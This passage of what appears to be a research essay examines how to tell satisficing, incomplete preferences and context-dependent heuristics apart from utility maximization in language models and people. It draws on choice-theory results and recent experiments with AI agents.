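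Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, describe a satisficer that takes the first acceptable option in a list, or the last option if none is acceptable. They prove that it chooses the same options as an agent that maximizes a two-level ranking (acceptable or unacceptable) and breaks ties in favour of the first acceptable option or the last unacceptable one. A record of final choices from such lists therefore cannot distinguish the satisficer from the maximizer.

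A satisficer can even pass a standard consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if an agent sometimes picks A when B is available, and sometimes picks B from another set that includes A, it also sometimes picks A from that other set. Rubinstein and Salant prove that a satisficer's recorded choices satisfy the axiom when a researcher cannot see the order of the options and records every option the agent chooses from each set under some order.

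Gambles can separate the two accounts. A maximizer with a step at 6 would give up a certain 5 for a 1 percent chance of 6. It would also always prefer a 99 percent chance of 6 to a 90 percent chance. A satisficer that considers 90 percent good enough would take whichever of the two it met first. A researcher can therefore use gambles to test the claim that satisficers maximize a step function.

Another reply is that the agent maximizes its payoff minus the cost of searching. If inspecting an option takes effort, it can be best to stop before finding the 10. When all uninspected options look alike, the best rule is to stop at the first option worth more than a threshold R, where R solves:

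average of max(z − R, 0) = cost of inspecting one more option

Here z is the payoff of the next option, so the left side is the expected improvement on an option worth R. Suppose each new option is equally likely to pay 0, 6, 7 or 10, whatever came before. At a cost of 1.5 per inspection, R is 5.67, and the agent accepts a 6 or higher. At a cost of 1, R is 6.5, and it accepts only a 7 or a 10. The number of options left doesn't affect R, as long as there is at least one.

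The accounts make different predictions when the researcher changes the task. In the table, the agent knows about each change, and inspection initially costs 1.5.

| Account | Options reordered | The 7 becomes a 12 | Inspection cost falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes payoff and sees every option | Still takes the 10 | Takes the 12 | No change |
| Maximizes a step utility and sees every option | May change, but only among acceptable options | No change | No change |
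| Maximizes payoff minus search costs | Takes the first option above 5.67 | Threshold rises to 8, so it rejects the 6 | Threshold rises to 6.5, so it rejects the 6 |
| Satisfices with a fixed level of 6 | Takes the first acceptable option | No change | No change |

Reordering options cannot by itself distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer with search costs. Improving an already acceptable option or lowering search costs can distinguish them. The result is less clear if the satisficer's aspiration level adapts, as Simon allowed. The researcher should therefore announce the change and look at the first choices that follow. A maximizer that understands the announcement should raise its threshold immediately, but an adaptive satisficer may need to find some good options first.

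A maximizer might also choose where to search. When options differ in how promising they are or how hard they are to inspect, the best method is economist Martin Weitzman's rule, which *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies to AI shopping agents. The searcher gives each option an index, inspects them from the highest index down, and stops when the best value found exceeds every remaining index. If a researcher moves the most promising option to the bottom of the list and labels it clearly, a maximizer should still inspect it first.

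### Watching people search

Satisficing can be as hard to refute as maximization. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) point out that any pattern of final choices is compatible with satisficing if nobody knows the order in which the person searched. An inferior choice might mean only that the person stopped before reaching the better option. They therefore propose recording how a person's provisional choice changes during the search.

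In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) ran such an experiment with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Most amounts were small, averaging about $4, but some were far larger.

In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38 percent of the time and lost $3.12 per round on average. In the main version, 76 students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards. This gave them a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option.

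The students mostly searched one option at a time and moved to better ones. Of the 76 students, 68 switched to higher amounts more consistently than at least 95 percent of random simulations. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount at which these students stopped searching.

| Number of options | Stopping threshold, short sums | Stopping threshold, long sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
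| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold for each kind of list correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short, and 78 percent when they were long. Stopping at random would match the threshold half the time. The students also didn't seem to stop after a fixed time, because those who found a large amount first were quick to stop, while those who switched most often took longer.

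Caplin and colleagues also tested a noisy maximizer, which inspects every option but makes mistakes in the sums. Its formula is the same as MEG's for a single choice with money as the utility. They fitted the size of the errors to the students' choices, but the model still performed much better than the students. With 40 long sums, it missed the best option 44 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the students. Errors that large would also have made the students switch to worse options more often than they did. A fitted step utility might predict the final choices better, but a model in which students inspect every option would still not explain why those who found a good one early also stopped early.

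The students could still have been maximizing with search costs. That would explain why their thresholds were lower for long sums, which take more effort. But their thresholds also rose with the number of options, which should have made no difference. In the main version, continuing to search became less worthwhile as time passed, because the computer was more likely to have already picked the moment that counted, so the best threshold would have fallen during the round. Caplin and colleagues found little evidence that the students' thresholds fell. The students' choices contradicted 32 percent of the comparisons implied by a falling threshold and 24 percent of those implied by a fixed one.

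This suggests that the students were following a rule of thumb, as Simon had proposed, though one that took some account of the task. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students brought a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options also helps people learn what is available. An eye-tracking experiment by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that people choosing under time pressure used a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing.

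### Order and stopping in AI agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim that AI agents satisfice, in *Magentic Marketplace*. They built a simulated market where AI assistants order meals or hire contractors for customers, and other AI agents reply for the businesses. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Position in the search results made little difference to the leading models. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents probably took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers.

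An agent that accepts any first offer would behave the same way, though. To show satisficing, the researchers would have to make some first offers unacceptable and check that the agent refuses them. They would also have to vary how much better the later offers were. If all the offers were equally good, a maximizer would lose nothing by taking the first.

Another result suggests that some agents accepted offers that didn't meet the customer's requirements. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 65 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4 percent with GPT-4o. A meal counted as a benefit only if it included everything the customer had asked for. An agent that insisted on this could cause a 65 percent drop only by paying very high prices or often failing to buy anything, which seems less likely.

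The agents may also have compared only a few businesses, since most models contacted a small fraction of those on offer, however many there were. An agent that samples a few options and takes the best is not a satisficer, because it has no acceptance level, but it can also be sensitive to order. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine that they had time to read three of seven papers submitted to a journal. Of these, 79 percent would have read the first paper and only 14 percent the fifth. Adding two papers at the end would put the fifth in the middle, which might improve its chances. For a satisficer that reads from the top, adding papers at the end would never make it choose an earlier one more often, as long as at least one paper was acceptable.

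Order effects are common in other studies of AI agents, but few of them look like satisficing:

- In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order in which they viewed products with matching prices or ratings, and they usually favoured the second. Rubinstein and Salant's satisficer would do this only if neither product was acceptable. Improving both products enough should then make it switch to the first.
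- *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports strong position effects that differ from model to model, even when the agents receive a plain list of product data instead of a web page.
- In *The Default Trap* (2026), reversing the order of an account list made agents 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to choose the option they had previously favoured.
- *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) finds that order changed 26 percent of a model's answers when it was unsure, against 4 percent when it was almost certain. Order may therefore matter because the model cannot tell which option is better.

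Studies of how agents stop searching are more informative. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that the order of the initial evidence affected final answers more when agents searched for documents themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. Stopping early would explain this, but agents may also give too much weight to what they read first. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling agents about limits and costs changed when they stopped but not what they stopped on. Most of these tests used small models. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a study called CaRT showed that models may decide to stop by counting turns instead of checking whether they have found a decisive fact. This resembles the fixed-time rule that Caplin and colleagues rejected as an explanation of how their students searched. An agent following such a rule ignores what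 it has found, so it is neither a satisficer nor a maximizer with search costs.

An agent's threshold is easier to see when the researcher controls what it gets by refusing. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used a bargaining game in which a model could accept an offer or reject it for a known alternative. Someone maximizing points would accept only offers worth more than the alternative. Only one of twelve models set its threshold there. When the alternative changed, two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three had no threshold at all, and one of those accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. If the other models understood the rules, these results are evidence that they weren't maximizing points. The results don't show that the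 models were satisficing, because a threshold that stays the same whatever the alternative pays could be an aspiration level or a number learned from descriptions of human players.

Researchers can also build a satisficer and give it the same test. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a simple one that learns from repeated choices. To value an action, it subtracts an aspiration level from the action's average payoff, then multiplies the difference by the share of past trials in which it chose that action. Suppose two actions both pay 6 on average, and the agent has tried one 80 times and the other 20 times. With an aspiration level of 5, their values are 0.8 and 0.2, so it stays with the familiar action. With a level of 8, the values are −1.6 and −0.4, so it tries the other one. Testing this agent with a utility-fitted measure at several aspiration levels would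 give the range of scores that a satisficer can get on that measure.

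## Telling indifference from incomplete preferences

A forced choice cannot show that a system has no ranking of two options, because every answer it permits is a ranking. Someone forced to choose between two jobs will name one whether they are exactly indifferent or have no view on which is better. If one job then gets slightly better, the indifferent person will prefer it, while the other person may still have no view. The difference matters for utility-fitted measures because a utility function can represent indifference, by giving both options the same number, but cannot represent a missing ranking.

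### What averaging over order hides

Because Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders of each pair, a model that always picks the option listed first comes out at 50–50, which they read as indifference. The same split could come from a model that has no ranking of the two options and picks by position, from one that picks at random, or from one that ignores the options. Analyzing the two orders separately will identify the model that picks at random, since its answers will be mixed in each. Replacing one option with something terrible will identify the model that ignores the options. But an indifferent model and a model with no ranking can give the same results in both checks.

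Mazeika and colleagues recognize that an agent might not rank every pair of options, and they call the missing rankings "preferential gaps". When GPT-4o compares $3,000 with a car, it tends to answer "A", which they interpret as indifference. But indifference should hold only at one precise amount. If the car is worth exactly $3,000 to the model, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If the model kept answering "A" at every amount from $2,000 to $6,000, but always chose $6,000 over $2,000, it couldn't be indifferent between the car and each of those two amounts. The other amounts they report, $1,000 and $10,000, are too far from $3,000 to show whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

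Some tests of completeness don't measure whether a model's preferences are complete. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, score a model by the probability that its answer is one of the permitted labels. They acknowledge that this measures whether the model keeps to the options it was given. A model that chose between "A" and "B" at random would get a perfect score, while one that answered "neither" to report a gap in its preferences would score lower.

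Buchanan and Foster also asked twelve models to choose between investments. They found that moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it. The ranking of the investments stayed fairly stable, and these changes affected choices only when two options were nearly tied. Order effects are therefore most visible in the same comparisons where a researcher would look for gaps in a model's preferences.

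### The small-improvement test

In the small-improvement test, a researcher slightly improves one of two options to see whether the agent then reliably chooses it, as an indifferent agent should. Let A be a job, A+ the same job with $500 more in salary, and B a different kind of job. The researcher first checks that the agent reliably chooses A+ over A but doesn't reliably choose either A or B over the other. The researcher then tests whether the agent reliably chooses A+ over B.

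A question with all three options is informative too, and it also distinguishes both agents from a satisficer that finds every job acceptable.

| Agent | A or A+ | A or B | A+ or B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | A+ | Either | A+ | A+ |
| Has no ranking of B against A or A+ | A+ | Either | Either | A+ or B |
| Satisficer that accepts all three | Either | Either | Either | Any of them |

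Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok (2006) grounded this reasoning in choice theory in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* On their account, an agent is indifferent between two options only if either can replace the other in every comparison. A and B fail this condition in the second row, because A loses to A+ but B does not.

The agent in the second row also breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. It sometimes picks A when B is available and sometimes picks B from all three, so the axiom requires it to sometimes pick A from all three. It never does, because A+ is also available. Eliaz and Ok proposed a weaker axiom that allows this. Under their axiom, an agent must choose an option x from a set only if, for every option y it chooses from that set, it has sometimes chosen x when y was available. The agent satisfies this axiom because it sometimes chooses A+ from all three and never chooses A when A+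 is available. A researcher who used only the standard axiom would record a sensible choice as an inconsistency.

With a language model, the researcher has to ask each question many times and compare rates. If the model chooses A+ over A 99 percent of the time, A and B have equal average utilities, and all three are equally noisy, it should also choose A+ over B 99 percent of the time. A rate near 50 percent would suggest a gap. Twenty answers are too few to measure a smaller effect, because a model that chose A+ over B 60 percent of the time would still choose it in ten or fewer of twenty answers about a quarter of the time.

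The size of the improvement also matters. If a model chooses A+ over A only 55 percent of the time, it would choose A+ over B only slightly more than half the time even if it were indifferent between A and B. If the improvement is enormous, the model may prefer A+ to B even if it has a preferential gap between A and B.

### How a fitted utility function can hide a gap

A Thurstonian model, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can reproduce the signs of a gap by giving B a very large variance. Suppose the means of A, A+ and B are −1.65, 1.65 and 0, and their standard deviations are 1, 1 and 100. The predicted probabilities are:

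- A+ over A: Φ(3.30/√2) = 0.99
- A over B: Φ(−1.65/√10,001) = 0.49
- A+ over B: Φ(1.65/√10,001) = 0.51

An agent with these numbers responds reliably to the $500 but does not reliably choose between B and either version of the job. The fit would be excellent, and anyone who looked only at the means would conclude that the agent ranks A+ above B and B above A.

The false variance makes B nearly tied with everything else on this scale. The formula predicts that the agent would choose B over an outcome with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1 only 51 percent of the time. But a person who cannot rank two good jobs still prefers both to a prison sentence, so comparing B with a few options that are clearly better or worse would expose the false variance.

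Improving both options is a stronger test. Let B+ be a slightly better version of B, and suppose the agent chooses A+ over A and B+ over B 99 percent of the time, while all four comparisons between the two kinds of job stay near 50 percent. No choice of means and variances can fit this pattern. Writing μ for an option's mean:

(μ(A+) − μ(B)) + (μ(B+) − μ(A)) = (μ(A+) − μ(A)) + (μ(B+) − μ(B))

Each difference on the right must be 2.33 times the combined standard deviation of its pair, since Φ(2.33) = 0.99. The left side pairs the same four options differently, which can increase the sum of the two combined standard deviations by a factor of at most √2. At least one difference on the left must therefore be at least 2.33/√2 = 1.65 times the combined standard deviation of its pair. The model must then predict that the agent chooses A+ over B, or B+ over A, at least 95 percent of the time.

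The proof assumes, as Mazeika and colleagues do, that each option's utility varies independently. An agent that cared mostly about money on some occasions and mostly about free time on others could produce the pattern while having a complete ranking every time, because its utilities for A and A+ would rise and fall together. This is close to the statistical models with several rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted, and to the theory of Dubra and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't rank two options when its utility functions disagree about them. The four-option test can show that one utility function with independent noise is the wrong description, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the agent has complete rankings that change between occasions or incomplete preferences.

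The problem would barely change an overall accuracy score. The model would mispredict about half of the pairs that the agent cannot rank, so if 4 percent of the held-out pairs were of this kind, accuracy would fall by about 2 percentage points. The researcher has to check how well the model fits the pairs where a gap in the agent's preferences seems likely.

### Methods from experiments with people

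In *Are Preferences Complete?*, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. However, a person might also pay to wait because they hope to learn something in the meantime, so the method does not isolate permanent gaps in preferences. A language model does not change between questions, but a researcher could instead let it refer the decision to a user for a small penalty.

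In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two gambles, and gave them a reason to answer carefully by basing payments on preferences estimated from their answers. About 40 percent of the subjects reported some incompleteness, though not often. When subjects were forced to choose, their answers contained more inconsistencies and reversals. Inconsistency in forced choices may therefore be a sign of incomplete preferences, and a researcher can check whether a model's forced choices are less consistent on pairs that it declines to rank when allowed to.

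### Letting a model decline to rank

Language models leave options unranked far more often than Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects did. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. The models could choose one value or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two neutral answers made up between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers.

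Not all of these answers reflect gaps in preferences. Someone with complete preferences might say "depends" because the question omits facts they need. For example, telling a small lie to protect a medical record is different from telling a large one to hide a crime. Developers also train many models to avoid taking sides, and a model loses nothing by answering neutrally. A follow-up that slightly improves one option could help distinguish the two neutral answers. If "Equal Preference" means indifference, the improvement should lead the model to choose, whereas if "Depends" means a missing ranking, it often should not.

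The neutral answers seem to mark comparisons where the model's preference is weak or unsettled. Mahajan and colleagues ranked the 16 values using only the decisive answers, then compared that ranking with one from forced choices in detailed moral dilemmas. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when both formats forced a choice, and about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. If models had given neutral answers at random, leaving those pairs out should not have raised the correlation this much.

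The answer format also changed the apparent effect of capability. Among 16 models scored on a general capability index, the two rankings matched more closely for more capable models when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, with a correlation of 0.58. When all questions forced a choice, the correlation was −0.2 and could easily have been chance. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models gave so few decisive answers that the two rankings no longer agreed.

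Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and counted answers such as "undecidable" or "incomparable" as violations of completeness. This is correct as a test of the axiom. But they present the axioms as requirements of rationality, so a model would score as less rational for accurately reporting a gap in its preferences than for making up a preference and sticking to it.

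Tak and colleagues also count a violation when a model's choice changes with the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same behaviour as a sign of indifference, which is compatible with completeness. Both groups adopt their interpretation of order effects before testing it.

The sample prompts in the *Sparks of Rationality* study allow "A", "B" or "Indifferent", but an answer of "Indifferent" can be misleading. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In its written reasoning, it went back and forth over the missing interest rate, expressed uncertainty, and ended with "Indifferent". This reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer, but it reads like a report of missing information. Offering $106 tomorrow instead would be a simple check of whether the model was indifferent.

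The best evidence that rankings can persist without a forced choice comes from *Whose Facts Win?* by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026). They gave 13 models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing, such as two dates of birth, and attributed each fact to a different type of source. They then measured how much the sources changed the probability of each answer. All 13 models ranked the four types of source without cycles, generally with governments first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

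Schuster and colleagues then added "Can't be answered" as an option. The rankings remained free of cycles in all 13 models, and 11 models kept the same order. If the direction of each of the six comparisons were random, only 24 of the 64 possible results would be free of cycles, so all 13 models would be very unlikely to avoid cycles by chance. The forced choice evidently did not create these rankings.

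The result is less informative about gaps in preferences, because an agent can satisfy transitivity without completeness, leaving many pairs unranked. Schuster and colleagues also averaged over thousands of conflicts and counted whichever source had the larger average effect as preferred, so their method would turn almost any difference into a ranking. The models varied widely in how often they abstained. When the facts had no sources attached, the three OLMo 2 models put at most 1 percent of their probability on "Can't be answered", while Qwen2.5 32B put 59 percent on it. Trusting a government registry more than a stranger is also a judgment about evidence, which a model could make without caring about any outcome.

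### Improving an option one step at a time

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) extended the idea of a small improvement to seven steps. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. One of these "ladders" starts with a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes and ends with the person feeling happier than ever before for just as long. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 ladders.

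When both options came from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step of the ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it. As the ladder option improves, a model should choose it over a given statement at least as often. This held at every step in only 59.5 percent of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations, and in 80.1 percent for the best configuration.

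*Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation by the same research group, MINT Lab, gives an example. Z.AI's model GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between each step of the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. Its rate of choosing the person's happiness fell twice, from the third step to the fourth and from the sixth to the seventh.

Sampling noise, preference cycles and gaps could each contribute to such failures. Noise would matter a great deal if the answers were independent. A model with even odds at all seven steps would then get its rates in the right order less than once in 500 tries, since a single answer out of twenty can break the order. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a more likely explanation than sampling noise, because a slight change of phrase can change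 the answer when two options are close, and the model will then repeat that answer in every trial.

The temperature also undermines one of their arguments. Ajayi and colleagues point out that models chose decisively in individual comparisons, with rates near 0 or 1, but inconsistently across them. At temperature 0, a model that leans 51 to 49 toward an option looks as decisive as one that leans 99 to 1. Near-indifference and incomplete preferences could therefore both produce answers that look confident but are inconsistent with each other.

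A falling rate is only sometimes a preference cycle. If a model chooses the third step over the alligator 70 percent of the time, the fourth step over the alligator 30 percent of the time, and the fourth step over the third, it has a cycle, as the slides describe. If the first two rates are 90 and 70 percent, the model usually prefers both steps to the alligator, so there is no cycle. The drop still violates strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Chawla and colleagues tested. The headline figure combines both kinds of failure. Ajayi and colleagues define one measure that looks for reversals across the 50 percent line and another that tests whether noise could explain a drop, but they report no results for either.

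If a gap covered a whole ladder, improving the ladder option should not change how it compares with the outside statement, but it usually seems to. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80 percent of the comparisons for each ladder and predicted the rest. Knowing the step improved the predictions in 95 percent of the combinations of model and ladder. A narrower gap could still exist, for example if a model ranked intense happiness above the alligator's life and faint contentment below it, but had no ranking for the steps in between.

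The test can also miss gaps. A model that had no ranking and always chose the first option would get a perfect score, because its pooled rate would be exactly 50 percent at every step and so would never fall. Flat rates therefore need a closer look. Claude Opus 4.6 had some of the highest scores, and its average rates hardly rose along the ladders, perhaps only because most outside statements were much better or much worse than every step.

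Ajayi and colleagues think general imprecision cannot explain the failures, because scores were low for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and high for life and species. Gaps in preferences would fit that pattern as well as conflicting values do. But these categories contain only one, three and four ladders respectively, too few to establish a pattern. General imprecision would also affect scores unevenly, because noise matters most where options are close in value.

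The results count against a single smooth ranking that accounts for all of these choices. They don't show how much of the misfit comes from the effect of wording near a tie, from real cycles, or from incomplete preferences. Rewording each step several times would help separate the first two, since drops caused by wording should shift to different steps while real cycles should stay at the same ones. The researchers could also compare ladders with each other, which would allow the test with two improvable options.

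### Whether a capable agent would keep its gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences may seem open to a money pump. It swaps A for B, which it does not rank against A, and then swaps B for A−, a slightly worse version of A that it does not rank against B. It ends up with something worse than it started with, without acting against a preference in either swap. If this were unavoidable, we would expect capable systems to complete their preferences.

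Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the agent can avoid it by following a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B, so it refuses A−. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has none between B and A−. Thornley has a practical interest in the question because he has proposed training AI agents to lack certain preferences.

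The rule makes choices depend on history. An agent that once gave up A will refuse to swap B for A−, while one that started with B may accept. A test that puts every question in a fresh conversation cannot detect this, and the difference will look like noise if the fitted utility function covers only the current options. Adding the whole history to each option would remove the error, but it would also reintroduce Shah's construction, which can fit any behaviour.

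John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to fill them. They picture the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The members may all do better if they agree in advance to accept some trades that one of them would otherwise veto.

Suppose an agent cares about pay and free time, has no exchange rate between them, and accepts an offer only if it gains on at least one scale and loses on neither. It expects one of two offers, with equal probability. The first adds 3 units of pay and takes away 1 unit of free time, and the second adds 3 units of free time and takes away 1 unit of pay. If the agent decides case by case, it rejects either offer and gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accept whichever offer comes, it expects to gain 1 unit on each scale. It therefore prefers the commitment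 under its own rule, and afterwards it will act like a maximizer of pay plus free time.

This seems right, and Thornley's rule does not prevent the loss, because it protects the agent from ending up worse off than before but not from missing a gain. However, the argument holds only if the agent can foresee its offers and commit to a plan, and only if the offers are suitable. If the second offer added only 0.2 units of free time, the agent would have to accept it more than five times as often as the first to gain any free time overall, and it would then lose pay. No commitment would improve both pay and free time, and the gap would remain.

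The dispute therefore depends partly on which opportunities an agent meets, and a researcher can vary these. The researcher could ask a model about each of two offers separately, then ask it to choose a policy for both. If the model rejects each offer alone but chooses a policy of accepting both, its preferences may have gaps that a utility function fitted only to its choice of policies would miss.

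## Telling one utility function from many context-dependent heuristics

A single utility function fixes how much each consideration counts. If a household assistant will pay $3 extra for a healthier dinner on Monday, it should pay the same on Tuesday, provided nothing relevant has changed. According to shard theory, the weight of each consideration should vary with the situation, even when the options stay the same. A measure that pools choices from many situations can miss this variation.

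### What should change with context

Suppose the assistant has to choose between a $5 dinner and a healthier one for $8. In one conversation, the user mentions a doctor's appointment and then an overdue bill. In another, the user mentions them in the reverse order. Both conversations contain the same facts, so a maximizer that understood them should order the same dinner after each. But if the assistant has a shard for thrift and a shard for health, and the latest topic activates the matching shard more strongly, it may order the cheap dinner after the first conversation and the healthier one after the second.

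The facts have to match across the conversations because maximizers also respond to information. An assistant that hears about the bill in only one conversation has a good reason to spend less after that one.

Shard theory also limits which contexts should matter. Shards form through reinforcement, so each should have the most influence in situations like those in which training rewarded it. A baby that has tasted juice, for example, should reach for it mainly in situations like those where it drank juice before. Without this limit, a defender could invent a new shard for every choice, and the theory would be as empty as the claim that a system maximizes some unrestricted utility function. A researcher who controls the training could test the prediction by rewarding thrift only in French conversations, then offering the same dinners in French and English. A general goal of saving money would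 instead affect choices in both languages.

### What low cycle rates and high accuracy can hide

Suppose a model always chooses the outcome that affects more people. Because it ranks outcomes by a single number, if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C, so its choices never form a cycle. GPT-4o's cycle rate of 2.5 percent is far below the 25 percent expected from random choices, but this single-cue rule would have an even lower rate.

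Some heuristics produce cycles. For example, a rule for comparing jobs might take the higher salary if the difference is more than $1,000, and otherwise take the shorter commute. Job A pays $52,000 with a 40-minute commute, B pays $51,200 with 30 minutes, and C pays $50,400 with 20 minutes. The rule chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. A low cycle rate is evidence against rules like this one, but only if the test includes options on which they would produce cycles.

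High accuracy can hide a change of context too. Suppose a system has a different ranking in each of two equally common contexts, always follows the ranking for the context it is in, and ranks 90 percent of pairs the same way in both. A utility function that copies either ranking predicts every choice in one context and 90 percent in the other, for an average of 95 percent. In general, if the contexts agree on a share *a* of the pairs, the best single function predicts this share of choices:

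accuracy = (1 + a) / 2

Even two unrelated rankings, which would agree on about half of the pairs, allow 75 percent, so GPT-4o's 92 percent is compatible with a substantial difference between contexts. A high score is even easier to reach on Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure, because it depends only on which outcome the model chose more often. If one context supplied 60 percent of the answers about every pair, its ranking would always match the majority answer, and a single function could score 100 percent.

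Looking for cycles in this system's pooled choices would not help. If one context is more common, the majority choice between any two options follows that context's ranking. If the two are equally common, an option wins a majority only when both contexts rank it higher, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. A cycle requires at least three contexts, for example three equally common ones with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The pooled choices then favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

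Strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Chawla and colleagues tested, can detect context-dependence even when there are only two contexts. If half the choices come from a context with the ranking ABC and half from one with the ranking CAB, the system always chooses A over B, and chooses B over C half the time. The condition then requires it to choose A over C every time, but it does so only half the time.

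### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues estimated how many violations a single noisy ranking would produce. They scored each item by its average win rate against the other items, then fitted a curve on which the probability of choosing an item never falls as its lead in score grows. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers for comparison.

When the researchers analyzed each combination of prompt wording and presentation order separately, the real answers still contained more violations than the simulated ones. In the task about whom a runaway car should hit, the average violation was between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points larger than in the simulations, depending on the model. Mixing different wordings or orders therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the real and simulated answers.

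Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model can account for the choices, using the term for a model in which every option has a fixed average utility plus independent noise with the same spread for all options. The term is often used more broadly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, let the utilities vary together in any way, as long as they produce a complete ranking on each occasion. This broader definition includes an agent that draws one of several rankings at random, as well as the alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose. Their result therefore rules out one ranking with independent, equally spread noise, but leaves open whether the system has a complete ranking every time it chooses.

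The alternative from Chawla and colleagues allows up to five rankings, each with its own weight, and lets some answers be coin flips. To test it, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the item pairs and predicted the choices between them. It improved on a single ranking most for the runaway car and for a factual task about which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations. They did not include a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each option. Such a model can also violate their condition, so some of the gain might disappear against this stronger single-ranking model.

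A model can also have several rankings without having several values. It took about three rankings to account for the answers that the model DeepSeek-R1 14B gave about American cities. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41 percent, put Denver third by population, while the main one put it 41st. Denver is 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", and it seems more natural to describe the model as unsure about Denver than as having two competing goals.

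These results favour neither shards nor incomplete preferences. Shard theory predicts that the context determines which influence is active, but the fitted model draws a ranking at random for each question, regardless of context. An agent with incomplete preferences could produce the same data if it followed one of its utility functions at random whenever they disagreed and it had to answer. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models choose as if they had several rankings.

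To support shard theory, a researcher would have to show that something about the situation predicts which ranking applies. The options themselves might predict it. For example, if a child's presence in a dilemma made age count for more, the pair of options would be part of the context, and the model's choices could form a cycle without any randomness. A random draw of rankings that ignores the pair cannot represent this.

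### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models rank violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. They used one-sentence descriptions from earlier research, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike. The situations were in six blocks of seven, from the most to the least severe. Within each block, the models said which of two situations was morally worse, and they saw each pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model.

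The researchers read the model's probabilities of answering "1" or "2" directly, rather than asking each question many times. For each set, they tested whether the model's majority choices fit a single ranking, whether it followed that ranking with at least 90 percent probability on every pair, and whether its probabilities fit a random mixture of rankings.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking, of 12 | At the 90 percent level | Sets that fit a mixture |
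|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

No model passed any of the tests in every case. Still, the 36 sets that fit a single ranking are far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of pairwise choice among seven options (0.24 percent) are free of cycles, so random choices would fit a single ranking in an average of about 0.14 sets out of 60.

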